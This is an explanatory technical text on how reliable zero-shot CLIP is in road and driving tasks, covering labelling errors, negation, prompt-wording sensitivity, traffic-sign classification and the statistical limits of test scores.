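
CelebA and Carla come with correct labels. For the other two, two people judged whether CLIP's answers were plausible, which is a more lenient standard. These are the accuracies with several prompts per class, in per cent:

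| Attribute | CelebA | Carla | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99 | 71 | 92 | 89 |
| Age (two groups) | 86 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| Skin colour (two groups) | 56 | 73 | – | – |
| Shirt colour | – | 45 | 78 | 66 |
| Trouser colour | – | 17 | 48 | 50 |

CLIP labelled gender well on real photographs. It labelled age less accurately than a program that always gave the most common answer would have. In Cityscapes, 48 of the 60 pedestrians were young, so always answering "young" would have scored 80 per cent, against CLIP's 65. In Carla, always answering "adult" would have scored 77 per cent, against CLIP's 59.

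CLIP almost completely failed to recognise trouser colour in Carla, where it identified only 6 per cent of blue trousers. Gannamaneni and colleagues believe that CLIP mostly responds to the dominant colour of the picture, whichever garment the prompt names. Its answers for shirts and trousers correlated at 0.90 in Carla and at 0.71 and 0.79 on the real images. Colour can also override shape. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), zero-shot CLIP identified 81 per cent of images in a fruit dataset, but only 51 per cent when the colours were changed. It tended to mistake a yellow eggplant for other yellow things, such as lemons.

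Better prompts can't fix CLIP's accuracy on every attribute. For pale skin in CelebA, Gannamaneni and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier directly to the correct labels, but even that could not separate the two groups, because CLIP's embeddings lack a clean boundary between them. With traffic signs, by contrast, a linear probe on the embeddings recovered most of the accuracy that the prompts had lost. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests that CLIP does better on attributes that people tend to mention in captions.

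The real pedestrians in this test were also unusually large in the picture, because the team discarded those covering less than 25,000 pixels, roughly 160 by 160. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers recognise distant people.

### How wrong labels corrupt a safety analysis

In a follow-up, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's labels to look for weaknesses in other networks, including pedestrian detectors. They checked 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate label quality. CLIP again labelled gender well, with precision and recall between 84 and 97 per cent on all three real driving and rail datasets. But it found only 30 per cent of brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100k, a large driving dataset, and 23 per cent in Cityscapes. In RailSem19,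 it found 55 per cent of construction workers, and 35 per cent of the people it labelled as construction workers were mislabelled.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a detector misses construction workers more often than other people. Let $e_S$ be its true error rate on workers, $e_N$ its error rate on everyone else, and $P$ the precision of the label "construction worker". If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the error rate among people with that label is

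$$e_C = P\,e_S + (1-P)\,e_N$$

In an invented example, a detector misses 30 per cent of workers and 10 per cent of other people. If the classifier labels workers with a precision of 65 per cent, the analyst measures a miss rate of 23 per cent for "workers". At a precision of 10 per cent, the measured rate would be 12 per cent, which would almost hide the detector's weakness on workers.

This happened in a test on CelebA, where the correct labels are known. A standard image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69 per cent of the portraits of women in hats. When CLIP's labels were used to identify that group, the error rate appeared to be 38 per cent. CLIP put 7,393 images in the group when only 2,947 belonged there, so anyone using its labels to check whether the dataset had enough such images would also have counted far too many.

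Wrong labels can also mislead engineers about the cause of a problem. CLIP can hardly recognise pale skin, yet with its raw labels, the worst group appeared to be people with hats and pale skin. The problem was hats, but an engineer who trusted that result might have collected more pictures of pale people.

Part of the damage is reversible. Let $e_{\bar C}$ be the error rate among people without the label, and $Q$ the share of them who really lack the attribute. Then

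$$e_S = \frac{Q\,e_C - (1-P)\,e_{\bar C}}{P+Q-1}$$

This correction raised the estimate for women in hats from 38 to 61 per cent, close to the true 69. For people in hats without a beard, it gave 69 per cent, well above the true 51. If $P + Q$ is close to 1, the label carries almost no information and the formula becomes unreliable. The researchers discard such groups, which removed the false result about pale skin.

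The correction still needs hand-checked images, and it assumes that CLIP and the detector fail independently. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A pedestrian who is dark, blurred or half hidden is likely to be hard for both.

### Congestion and cracked pavement

Prajapati, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Visual Language Models for Transportation Engineering Problems*, tested CLIP on two yes-or-no tasks, detecting congestion in 1,010 images from Iowa highway cameras and detecting cracks in 5,208 close-ups of pavement. Both sets were about half positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For each task, they tried five pairs of class names with both CLIP and BLIP, which was trained to match images with text and to write captions.

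| Task | Class names | CLIP accuracy (%) | BLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | "Congested" / "Non-congested" | 76 | 86 |
| Congestion | "Congested lanes" / "Non-congested lanes" | 76 | 94 |
| Congestion | "Lanes with congestion" / "Lanes without congestion" | 66 | 93 |
| Congestion | "Queued traffic" / "Free-flow traffic" | 77 | 49 |
| Congestion | "Congested lanes" / "Free-lanes" | 88 | 87 |
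| Cracks | "Cracked" / "Non-Cracked" | 79 | 50 |
| Cracks | "Cracks present" / "Cracks absent" | 68 | 71 |
| Cracks | "Cracked surface" / "Non-Cracked surface" | 79 | 57 |
| Cracks | "Cracked pavement" / "Crack-free pavement" | 74 | 61 |
| Cracks | "Crack" / "No crack" | 70 | 50 |

With its best pair of class names, CLIP had an F1 score of 0.89 on congestion, against 0.90 for a network trained for the task. On cracks, CLIP scored 0.78 against 0.86. These comparisons slightly favour CLIP because the team chose the best of five pairs using the same images on which it reports results. CLIP's average accuracy over the five pairs was 77 per cent for congestion and 74 per cent for cracks.

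CLIP, BLIP and the generative model LLaVA-NeXT made similar mistakes. At night, lights led them to classify empty roads as congested. If one lane flowed freely, they tended to classify the whole road as uncongested, even with a queue in the next lane. They also mistook rough surfaces for cracks and missed cracks near the edge of the picture.

Congestion also depends on speed, which a single image doesn't show. *Ordinal Scale Traffic Congestion Classification with Multi-Modal Vision-Language and Motion Analysis* (2025) therefore combines CLIP prompts for five levels of congestion with motion analysis. Generative models also have difficulty estimating traffic speed, which *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) names as a particular weakness of the model it uses.

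Road maintenance depends on a crack's direction and position as well as its presence. In an example from *Vision-Language Foundation Models for Comprehensive Automated Pavement Condition Assessment* (2026), the generative model InternVL-3.5-8B misclassified a transverse crack, which runs across the road, as longitudinal. It classified the crack correctly only after fine-tuning.

In *RoadBench*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a version of CLIP for road damage and gave its image encoder explicit information about each patch's position and the direction of any crack in it. They report that it beats the best image-only model by 19.2 per cent in detection accuracy. But they trained it on road damage, and GPT-4o generated the dataset's 100,000 images, so the result is little evidence of how well zero-shot CLIP works on real roads.

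### Negated class names

Two of the congestion pairs use "Congested lanes" for the positive class and differ only in the other name. Changing that name from "Non-congested lanes" to "Free-lanes" raised CLIP's accuracy from 76 to 88 per cent. Avoiding negation isn't enough by itself, since the pair "Queued traffic" and "Free-flow traffic" scored only 77 per cent. All five crack pairs define the second class by the absence of cracks, so the study doesn't show whether a name describing the intact surface, such as "smooth asphalt", would have worked better.

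There is good reason to suspect negation. If the text encoder gives "congested" and "non-congested" nearly the same embedding, the margins are small, and the direction of $w_1 - w_2$, which decides the answer, may have little to do with traffic.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP-type models often give a statement and its negation similar embeddings. In one test, a model had to choose the correct caption from four, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent. On a set of everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption named things in the picture, but only 3 per cent of the time when it said something was absent. CLIP tended to choose captions that named an object in the picture, even if they denied it was there. Larger versions did no better, nor did SigLIP.

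Their images were not road scenes, but the cause probably applies to road scenes too. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that captions with negations often don't match their images. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues still describe CLIP-type models as typically failing on negated queries. They found a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation and used it to make CLIP respond better to "no" without fine-tuning.

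A simpler remedy is to keep negation out of the prompts. Prajapati and colleagues used OWL-ViT, an object detector built on CLIP, to find motorcyclists without helmets. It did poorly with full sentences such as "A person on a motorbike without wearing helmet". So they used it to detect motorbikes, people and helmets, and a short program marked riders as helmetless if their box did not overlap with a helmet. This gave an F1 score of 0.77 for riders without helmets and 0.95 for riders with them. A detector trained on 2,500 labelled images scored 0.93 and 0.98.

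### Counts, distances and small details

CLIP learned only what helps match a whole image with its caption. Fog or a residential street is visible across much of the image, and a caption may well mention it. Captions seldom state the number of lanes or the distance to a car, which depend on how parts of the image relate to each other.

The limited evidence on road scenes fits this explanation. The original CLIP did poorly at counting and at judging the distance to the nearest car. All the models that Elhenawy and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, had more trouble as intersections went from three arms to five. Molmo-72B, one of the generative models that Ünal and colleagues tested, struggled to count lanes.

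A caption-trained model is also a poor way to estimate distance when a vehicle can measure it directly. Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) suggest taking some labels from other sources, such as a depth sensor.

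## How much does the wording of the prompts change the result?

Renaming one of two classes raised CLIP's accuracy on traffic congestion from 76 to 88 per cent, with the same model and images. In other published tests, changing the wording moved accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 39 points. The effect depends on the model, the dataset and the part of the prompt that changes.

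### Class name, template and averaging

Setting up a zero-shot classifier involves naming each class, choosing a template for the names, and deciding whether to use one prompt per class or the average of several. OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* lists the class names and templates behind CLIP's published scores, including those for GTSRB.

Most of the 43 class names combine what the sign looks like with what it means, as in "red and white triangle with deer warning". Some give only the meaning, like "stop" (class 14), or only the appearance, like "empty red and white circle" (class 15, the ban on all vehicles). Two names contain misspellings, "horizonal" and "bicyle", which anyone reproducing the scores has to copy.

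The file has three templates for GTSRB. One is 'a zoomed in photo of a "…" traffic sign', and the other two replace "zoomed in" with "centered" and "close up". A template can clarify what a class name refers to, since "stop" alone could mean many things. The quotation marks may also matter, since Radford and colleagues found that they helped on datasets where CLIP had to recognize a word or number in the image.

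To average $T$ prompts for class $k$, the program embeds each one and divides it by its length, which gives the unit vectors $w_{k,1}, \dots, w_{k,T}$. It then takes their mean and divides by the length again:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{k,t}, \qquad w_k = \frac{m_k}{\lVert m_k \rVert}$$

The zero-shot head still has one vector per class, so averaging doesn't slow down classification. An image's score for class $k$ is now its average cosine with the $T$ prompts, divided by $\lVert m_k \rVert$. Averaging partly cancels the quirks of individual prompts and keeps what the prompts share.

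Dividing by the length $\lVert m_k \rVert$ slightly raises the score of a class with very varied prompts on every image, whether or not the image belongs to that class. The length is 1 only if all the prompts have the same embedding, and it shrinks as the embeddings diverge. Using the same templates for every class keeps this advantage roughly equal.

### How much wording matters on general datasets

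On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by replacing bare class names with the single template "a photo of a …". Averaging 80 templates added a further 3.5 points. Together, better prompts and averaging raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets. Training with four times the compute gave about the same gain, but the prompt changes add almost no compute.

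*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) varies class names and templates separately. OpenAI's rewritten ImageNet class names did better than the originals, which come from the lexical database WordNet. With a further improved version of OpenAI's names, the short template "itap of …" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture") gained almost 1 point over the bare name. Some of the standard templates, such as "a … in a video game", did worse than "itap". The pattern was the same across models with different architectures and training data.

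An average over many datasets can hide large effects on a few of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 templates and sorted the changes into six types. Each type has two or three groups, such as templates with and without an article. Their Prompt Robustness Score compares the accuracy of the best group, $S_{\text{best}}$, with the average accuracy of the other groups, $\bar S_{\text{others}}$:

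$$\text{PRS} = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - \bar S_{\text{others}}}{S_{\text{best}}} \times 100\%$$

A lower score means that the wording matters less. If long templates get 40 per cent of images right and short ones 30, the score is 25 per cent. These are some of the scores for zero-shot CLIP:

| What changes in the template | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
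| Article ("a photo of a …" / "a photo of …") | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Synonym for "photo" | 4.2 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 |
| Length | 1.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| Grammatical person ("we take" / "she takes") | 2.7 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Tense | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 17.6 |
| Positive or negative tone | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

Ten of the eleven datasets have an average between 2.3 and 4.6 per cent. The exception is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land types such as forest and pasture. Even the tense of the verb in the prompt affects the result on EuroSAT, although tense has nothing to do with what the image shows.

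None of the eleven is a traffic-sign dataset, although Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, includes a "stop sign" class. Traffic signs may well be closer to EuroSAT's satellite images than to ImageNet, since signs and satellite images are both specialised subjects that captions seldom describe, but this is a guess. The score also compares whole groups of templates, so it can miss large differences between templates in the same group.

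Li and colleagues also trained a module that reduced the average score to about 0.1 per cent or less on every dataset. But the module needed 16 labelled images per class, so the resulting classifier is no longer zero-shot.

The jump of almost 39 points comes from Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper3-CLIP*. Hyper3-CLIP is a CLIP-style model with embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies. The team checked how its accuracy depended on prompts for three datasets, of food, birds and flowers. The templates inherited from earlier work were terse, such as "flowers : …" and "bird pics : …". The team replaced them all with "a photo of a …" and ran the same test on two rival models. The table gives mean accuracy per class, in per cent:

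| Model | Three datasets, terse templates | Three datasets, "a photo of a …" | All 16 datasets, terse templates on three | All 16 datasets, "a photo of a …" on three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.1 | 35.9 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| UNCHA | 33.9 | 37.9 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.3 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 47.8 |

With the terse templates, Hyper3-CLIP does little better than guessing, which would average about 0.8 per cent accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues suspect that it handles such short prompts badly because it was trained on longer phrases. The other two models gained only 3 to 4 points from the change of template, so the large drop is specific to Hyper3-CLIP and is weak evidence about CLIP in general.

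Changing the template also reverses the ranking. On the 16-dataset average, Hyper3-CLIP ranks last of the three models with the terse templates and first with the other templates. A half-point difference between two models therefore means little unless someone has checked how it depends on the prompts. This suite has no traffic-sign dataset either.

### Prompts for traffic signs

On TS-1M, longer descriptions helped zero-shot CLIP a little and badly hurt the version fine-tuned on class names. Zhao and colleagues based these descriptions on official regulations and also tested their two parts, the scene and the traffic rule, separately. They fine-tuned another copy of CLIP with the descriptions in its training prompts. The table gives the percentage of images that each version got right:

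| Prompt used in the test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on class names | Fine-tuned with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 6.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Name and scene | 8.1 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Name and rule | 8.5 | 74.5 | 95.3 |
| Name, scene and rule | 9.7 | 67.4 | 95.8 |

For the zero-shot model, the scene and the rule each add less than 2 points, and together they add 3.

Fine-tuning with descriptions mainly makes the model less sensitive to changes in prompt wording. The model fine-tuned with descriptions loses only 1.5 points when the test prompts leave them out, whereas the one fine-tuned on bare names loses 28 points when the test prompts add them. The best result with descriptions, 95.8 per cent, is just 0.3 points above the best with names alone.

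*TSCLIP* used similar descriptions. Its dataset covers 46 common sign classes, with about 191,000 images from ten sources. Nine sources are national or regional and one is worldwide. The German source is GTSRB, reduced to 31 classes and 35,939 images. No single source has all 46 classes, so the team trained on two sources, either China and Slovenia or Russia and the United States, and tested on the other eight.

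Each prompt has two parts. The sign part gives the category and its traffic rule. The scene part describes the category in detail, along with the sign's appearance (pattern, colour, font and shape), its surroundings and the image quality.

To preserve CLIP's breadth, an earlier method called Wise-FT fine-tunes the whole model and then blends its weights once with those of the original. *TSCLIP* does the blending after every epoch $t$ of $T$:

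$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{train}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{2T}}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{L_{\text{train}} + L_{\text{zero-shot}}}{L_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is a loss, and $\gamma$ scales $\beta$, the original model's share. Of the four values of $\gamma$ tested, 5 was the best. With $\gamma = 5$, the first fraction falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over the ten epochs and the second approaches 1 as the training loss shrinks, so the original model contributes a little over a tenth of the weights at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, it would contribute at least half, and accuracy fell during training.

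Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy averages 19.6 per cent over the eight test sources for the first pair, China and Slovenia, and 21.1 per cent for the second. On single sources, its accuracy ranges from 9.4 per cent for Turkey to 33.2 per cent for China. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first pair raises the average to 72.3 per cent, Wise-FT reaches 74.4 per cent, and the full *TSCLIP* method reaches 77.0 per cent.

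To find out how much of this came from the prompts, the team started with Wise-FT and added one component at a time:

| Variant | Score (%) | Gain over Wise-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Wise-FT | 73.75 | – |
| With scene descriptions | 74.10 | 0.35 |
| With rule descriptions | 74.12 | 0.37 |
| With both | 74.55 | 0.80 |
| With both, blended after every epoch | 75.67 | 1.92 |
| With both, and an adaptive share $\beta$ | 76.83 | 3.08 |

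The sign-specific prompts add 0.8 points. The team measured this gain after fine-tuning with these prompts, so it doesn't show how much they would help zero-shot CLIP. The gain may also be partly noise, because Wise-FT scores 73.75 in this comparison and 74.42 in the main results with the same settings, a difference nearly as large as the gain.

The effect of wording on GTSRB is harder to establish. The TS-1M comparison has no separate result for German signs. In the *TSCLIP* tests, zero-shot CLIP gets 27.8 per cent of German signs right, below the 35.7 to 50.3 per cent that Radford and colleagues report for five versions with OpenAI's prompts. But the list of classes also differs, and the version of CLIP may too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a test would run one version of CLIP on the same 12,630 test images several times, changing only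 the prompts. This would take little computing time, because the image embeddings could be reused and only the 43 text vectors would change.

### When rewording cannot change an answer

For a single image, one can compute the new scores and see whether the answer changes. The zero-shot head is linear, so there is also a guarantee that covers all images if the class vectors change only slightly.

Suppose that rewording changes the class vectors from $w_k$ to $w_k'$, and that none of them moves further than $d$. The image embedding $z$ has length 1, so no score can change by more than $d$:

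$$|w_k' \cdot z - w_k \cdot z| \le \lVert w_k' - w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \le d$$

In the worst case, the top class's score falls by $d$ and another class's rises by $d$, so the margin between them shrinks by $2d$. If the top class's original margin over the runner-up was larger than $2d$, the answer stays the same, because every other class was at least as far behind.

For unit vectors, the distance follows from the cosine $c$ between the old and new prompts:

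$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

| Cosine between old and new prompt | Distance $d$ | Margin needed to guarantee the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.283 |
| 0.98 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.447 | 0.894 |

The guarantee covers an answer with a margin of 0.03 only if $d$ is below 0.015, which requires a cosine of about 0.9999. A cosine of 0.98 allows each vector to move by 0.2, more than ten times too far. If only one class gets a new prompt, the margin can shrink by at most $d$, and the required cosine drops only to about 0.9996. For almost any real change of words, the guarantee will therefore cover few answers or none.

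The worst case occurs only if each class vector moves in exactly the wrong direction for the image. If the vectors moved in random directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, a distance of 0.2 would typically change a score by $0.2/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.009, and the margin between two classes by about 0.012. Most answers with a margin of 0.03 would then stay the same, but many with a margin of 0.01 would change. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

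A change of template also tends to move all the class vectors in a similar way. If it added the same vector $a$ to each of them, every score would change by $a \cdot z$ and the ranking would stay the same. An answer can change only if the class vectors move differently from one another. The answers may therefore stay the same even when $d$ is large, and a new template may do less harm than an equally large change to one class name.

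The linear probe shows that better class vectors exist than those from the prompts. *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026) looks for them close to the prompts. The scores depend only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the span of the class vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). With 43 classes and 512-dimensional embeddings, the classifier uses at most 43 dimensions.

Zeng tested whether this discards the information needed to tell the classes apart. He projected labelled images into the span, averaged them for each class, and assigned each test image to the nearest average. On 12 datasets, this method was far more accurate than zero-shot CLIP with the same class names. The span therefore holds that information, and the weakness lies in the individual class vectors. The quality of the template did not seem to affect how well the span separated the classes.

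This result shows that weighted sums of the existing text vectors can make a much better classifier, but finding the weights took labelled images. There may be no English prompt whose embedding matches those sums.

### One sign in three wordings

GTSRB's class 15 is an empty white disc with a red border. The German road traffic regulations define it as a prohibition of vehicles of all kinds, most drivers would call it "no vehicles", and it is listed as "empty red and white circle" in OpenAI's class names. Putting each description into the template 'a close up photo of a "…" traffic sign' gives three prompts for the same sign.

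Each wording has a weakness. People rarely use the legal phrase in captions, and the sign doesn't depict a vehicle. The plain name is shorter and more familiar, but it contains a negation. Negation tends to have little effect on CLIP's embeddings, so the name's embedding may be close to that of "vehicles". The visual description fits the picture but shares the phrase "red and white circle" with 11 other names on OpenAI's list.

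Some evidence favours plain words. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) learns a new vector for each class name from labelled images, then finds the ordinary words closest to it. On driving data, the vectors for specialist terms such as "pedestrian" moved towards more common words.

In this invented example, the prompt for the sign that bans trucks has a cosine similarity of 0.262 with an image of the empty sign and 0.270 with an image of the truck sign.

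| Prompt for class 15 | Empty sign: cosine | Empty sign: answer | Truck sign: cosine | Truck sign: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | 0.241 | wrong | 0.236 | right |
| Plain name | 0.255 | wrong | 0.251 | right |
| Visual description | 0.274 | right | 0.272 | wrong |

The visual description corrects the model's label for the first image but makes its label for the second wrong. A new prompt for one class can cause the model to mislabel images from any of the other 42, so checking only images of the renamed sign would overstate how well the prompt works.

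Averaging the three prompts doesn't help here. If each pair of prompts has a cosine of 0.8, the length $\lVert m_k \rVert$ is 0.93. Dividing the average cosines of 0.257 and 0.253 by this length gives scores of 0.276 and 0.272, so class 15 again scores highest on both images. This is partly because class 15 has three prompts and the truck sign has only one, which raises class 15's score on every image by nearly 0.02. A fair comparison would give the truck sign three wordings as well.

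A language model can take over the tedious work of writing several descriptions for every sign. *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) replaced hand-written templates with descriptions that a language model generated for each class, which produced more accurate prompts with far less writing by hand. For traffic signs, someone would still have to check the descriptions against the designs in the country concerned. *TSCLIP* notes that no-overtaking signs in China and the United States have their own patterns, and that stop signs in several countries carry text in the local language. A description of the German no-passing sign, with its red car and black car, would be wrong for an American one.

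### Choosing prompts fairly

Trying several wordings on the test images and keeping the best is the easiest way to choose a prompt, but it inflates the score because the top result is likely to be partly due to chance. Ten equally accurate prompts would still score slightly differently on those images, and the highest score would be above their true accuracy.

The size of the inflation depends on how many independent examples the test contains. At a true accuracy $p$ of 50 per cent, the standard error of a score on $n$ independent images is

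$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $n = 12{,}630$ images, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. But those images show only 421 physical signs. If CLIP always got all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, $n$ would effectively be 421 and the standard error would be 2.4 points.

If ten prompts are equally good and their results are independent, the best result is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. Choosing the best prompt would therefore raise the score by 0.7 to 3.7 points by chance. The effect is smaller when prompts share many of their errors, as different prompts for the same signs do, but it could still be as large as the 3 points that full descriptions added on TS-1M.

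Choosing a separate wording for each class is even riskier. Three options for each of 43 classes give more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations. GTSRB's smallest classes have only two physical signs in the test set, so one badly lit sign could determine which wording scores best.

Labelling errors can also make a worse prompt score higher. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* found that some odd templates did well on ImageNet classes with many labelling errors. Only 32 per cent of the images in the "polecat" class are labelled correctly, so a prompt that scores well there may be matching the wrong labels.

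A fair test keeps the choice of prompts apart from the final score. For GTSRB, it could go like this:

1. Write the candidate names and templates before looking at any results, using the sign chart and the regulations.
2. Compare them on images from the training part, which shows about 1,300 physical signs, none of which appears in the test part.
3. Fix the complete list, including the number of prompts per class and the way of averaging them.
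4. Run the test images through the classifier and report the result for the chosen list.
5. Run the other candidates as well, and report the lowest, average and highest scores without changing the choice.

Step 2 uses labels, so under a strict definition the result is no longer zero-shot, even though the encoders' weights don't change. Radford and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with CLIP, which they repeatedly checked on full validation sets during development. A real zero-shot user could not do that. Someone without labelled images can skip step 2, choose one list in advance and report the spread of results over the others. Zhao and colleagues came close to this on TS-1M. They did not use test labels to select the descriptions, and they published the results for all four combinations.

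The images used to choose the wording must also resemble those the classifier will be used on. In *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, the learned name for "traffic light" drifted far from its original meaning. The few examples showed only mobile traffic lights, and some were mislabeled. A person who picks words by their score on the same examples could choose a poor name for the same reason.

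The spread in accuracy across prompt wordings should be reported for each class as well as for the average. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), CLIP ViT-B/16 with averaged prompts classifies 68.6 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes. Its accuracy is 10 per cent on the worst class and averages 25.9 per cent on the ten worst. A new list of sign prompts could raise the overall score while lowering accuracy on stop signs, and only results for each class would show this.

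The prompts have to stay the same after the test. Even correcting the spelling of "horizonal" changes a row of the zero-shot head and may change some of the answers. Anyone who makes such a correction should rerun the test or use a certificate that covers new prompts, as discussed later.

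## What does a test score establish, and can the classifier know when to abstain?

A test score estimates how often a classifier would be right on new images collected in the same way. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of independent test images, which is small for rare signs. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score on a rare sign and still have a high error rate on new images of it.

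Suppose a classifier gets all $n$ test images of one sign right. If its true error rate on that sign is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of a perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a classifier makes no mistakes on 60 images, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 4.9 per cent. A classifier that misreads one sign in 21 would still pass this test without an error about one time in 20. A single mistake among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7 per cent. For larger tests with no mistakes, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the bound, where $n$ is the number of images. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 images without a mistake.

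The smallest classes in GTSRB's test set have 60 images each, showing only two physical signs per class. Six of the 43 classes are this small, including the speed limit of 20 and the pedestrian warning. The largest class has 750 test images.

### Thirty pictures of the same sign

The bound of 4.9 per cent assumes that the 60 images are independent, and they are not. If a sticker covers part of a sign, it probably appears in all 30 frames. In the worst case, all 30 frames count as a single image. The table gives the 95 per cent upper bound after a perfect score under both assumptions:

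| Test images | Images | Physical signs | Bound if every image is independent | Bound if only signs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest class | 60 | 2 | 4.9% | 77.6% |
| Largest class | 750 | 25 | 0.40% | 11.3% |
| Whole test part | 12,630 | 421 | 0.02% | 0.71% |

The truth lies somewhere between the last two columns. Stallkamp and colleagues kept several frames per sign because the view changes as the car approaches. Distant signs have few pixels, close ones may have motion blur, and the light can change. If errors on two frames of the same sign have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth roughly

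$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 29\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 60 images count as about 15 and the bound is 18 per cent. At 0.5 they count as about four, and the bound is 54 per cent.

This correlation is hard to measure on the test part because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled its images and did not record which frames belong together in the released data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) studies uncertainty over successive frames, so it uses only the 1,307 series in the training part.

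Testers of a zero-shot classifier can do the same. The classifier has not learned from GTSRB's training labels, so the training images are as good a test as the official test set, provided that nobody used them to choose the prompts. They show three times as many signs as the test set and are grouped by sign, so a tester can count errors per sign as well as per image. But the rarest classes still have only seven signs each.

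More signs would help, but collecting them would take a lot of driving. In ten hours the team recorded 2,416 signs of all kinds, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a single class. GTSRB has about 100 signs in its most common class and nine in its rarest. At those rates, collecting 2,995 different signs would take roughly 300 hours for the most common class and 3,300 for the rarest. The classifier would also have to label every one correctly.

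### Copied images, cropped signs and unknown signs

More test images don't help if the test differs from the task. One concern with models trained on web data is that they may have already seen the test images. GTSRB is free to download, so copies could have ended up in a web-scale training set. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for duplicates of their test sets and detected no duplicates of GTSRB images, but their search doesn't cover later models, which learned from other collections.

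The original files would make poor training material for a contrastive model because the Institut für Neuroinformatik distributes them in PPM, a format that web browsers generally don't display, and with class numbers instead of names. Converted copies in articles and tutorials are more concerning because they may have captions. Overlap with the training data would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't explain why CLIP does badly on signs, but it could exaggerate the progress of newer models.

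GTSRB also doesn't test whether a system can find the sign. A separate benchmark from the Institut für Neuroinformatik, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, tests this with 900 street scenes that contain zero to six signs each. A system in a car has to do both, so if its detector finds 95 per cent of the signs and its classifier names 95 per cent of those correctly, it gets about 90 per cent of the signs right. The detector will also sometimes pass the classifier things that aren't signs, such as a round logo on a truck.

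The classifier has to label the logo as a traffic sign because its list contains only traffic signs. It also has to give a wrong label to any real sign missing from the list, including signs from the 27 classes that GTSRB leaves out. A score on the 43 classes doesn't measure how the classifier handles images outside those classes.

A high percentage does not rule this out. Suppose an unlisted sign has cosines of 0.22, 0.17 and 0.16 with the three prompts on a list. The best match is well below the 0.28 of the stop sign in the earlier example, yet the classifier gives it a probability of 99 per cent. Raising or lowering all the cosines by the same amount does not change the softmax output, so the percentage does not measure how well the image fits the list as a whole.

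The raw cosine similarity carries some information about whether any class fits the image, so a program could abstain when the highest similarity is too low. Choosing that threshold requires examples of both known and unknown signs, though, and a blurred stop sign may well score lower than a sharp picture of something else. An "other traffic sign" class is easy to add, but its prompt doesn't describe what any particular sign looks like.

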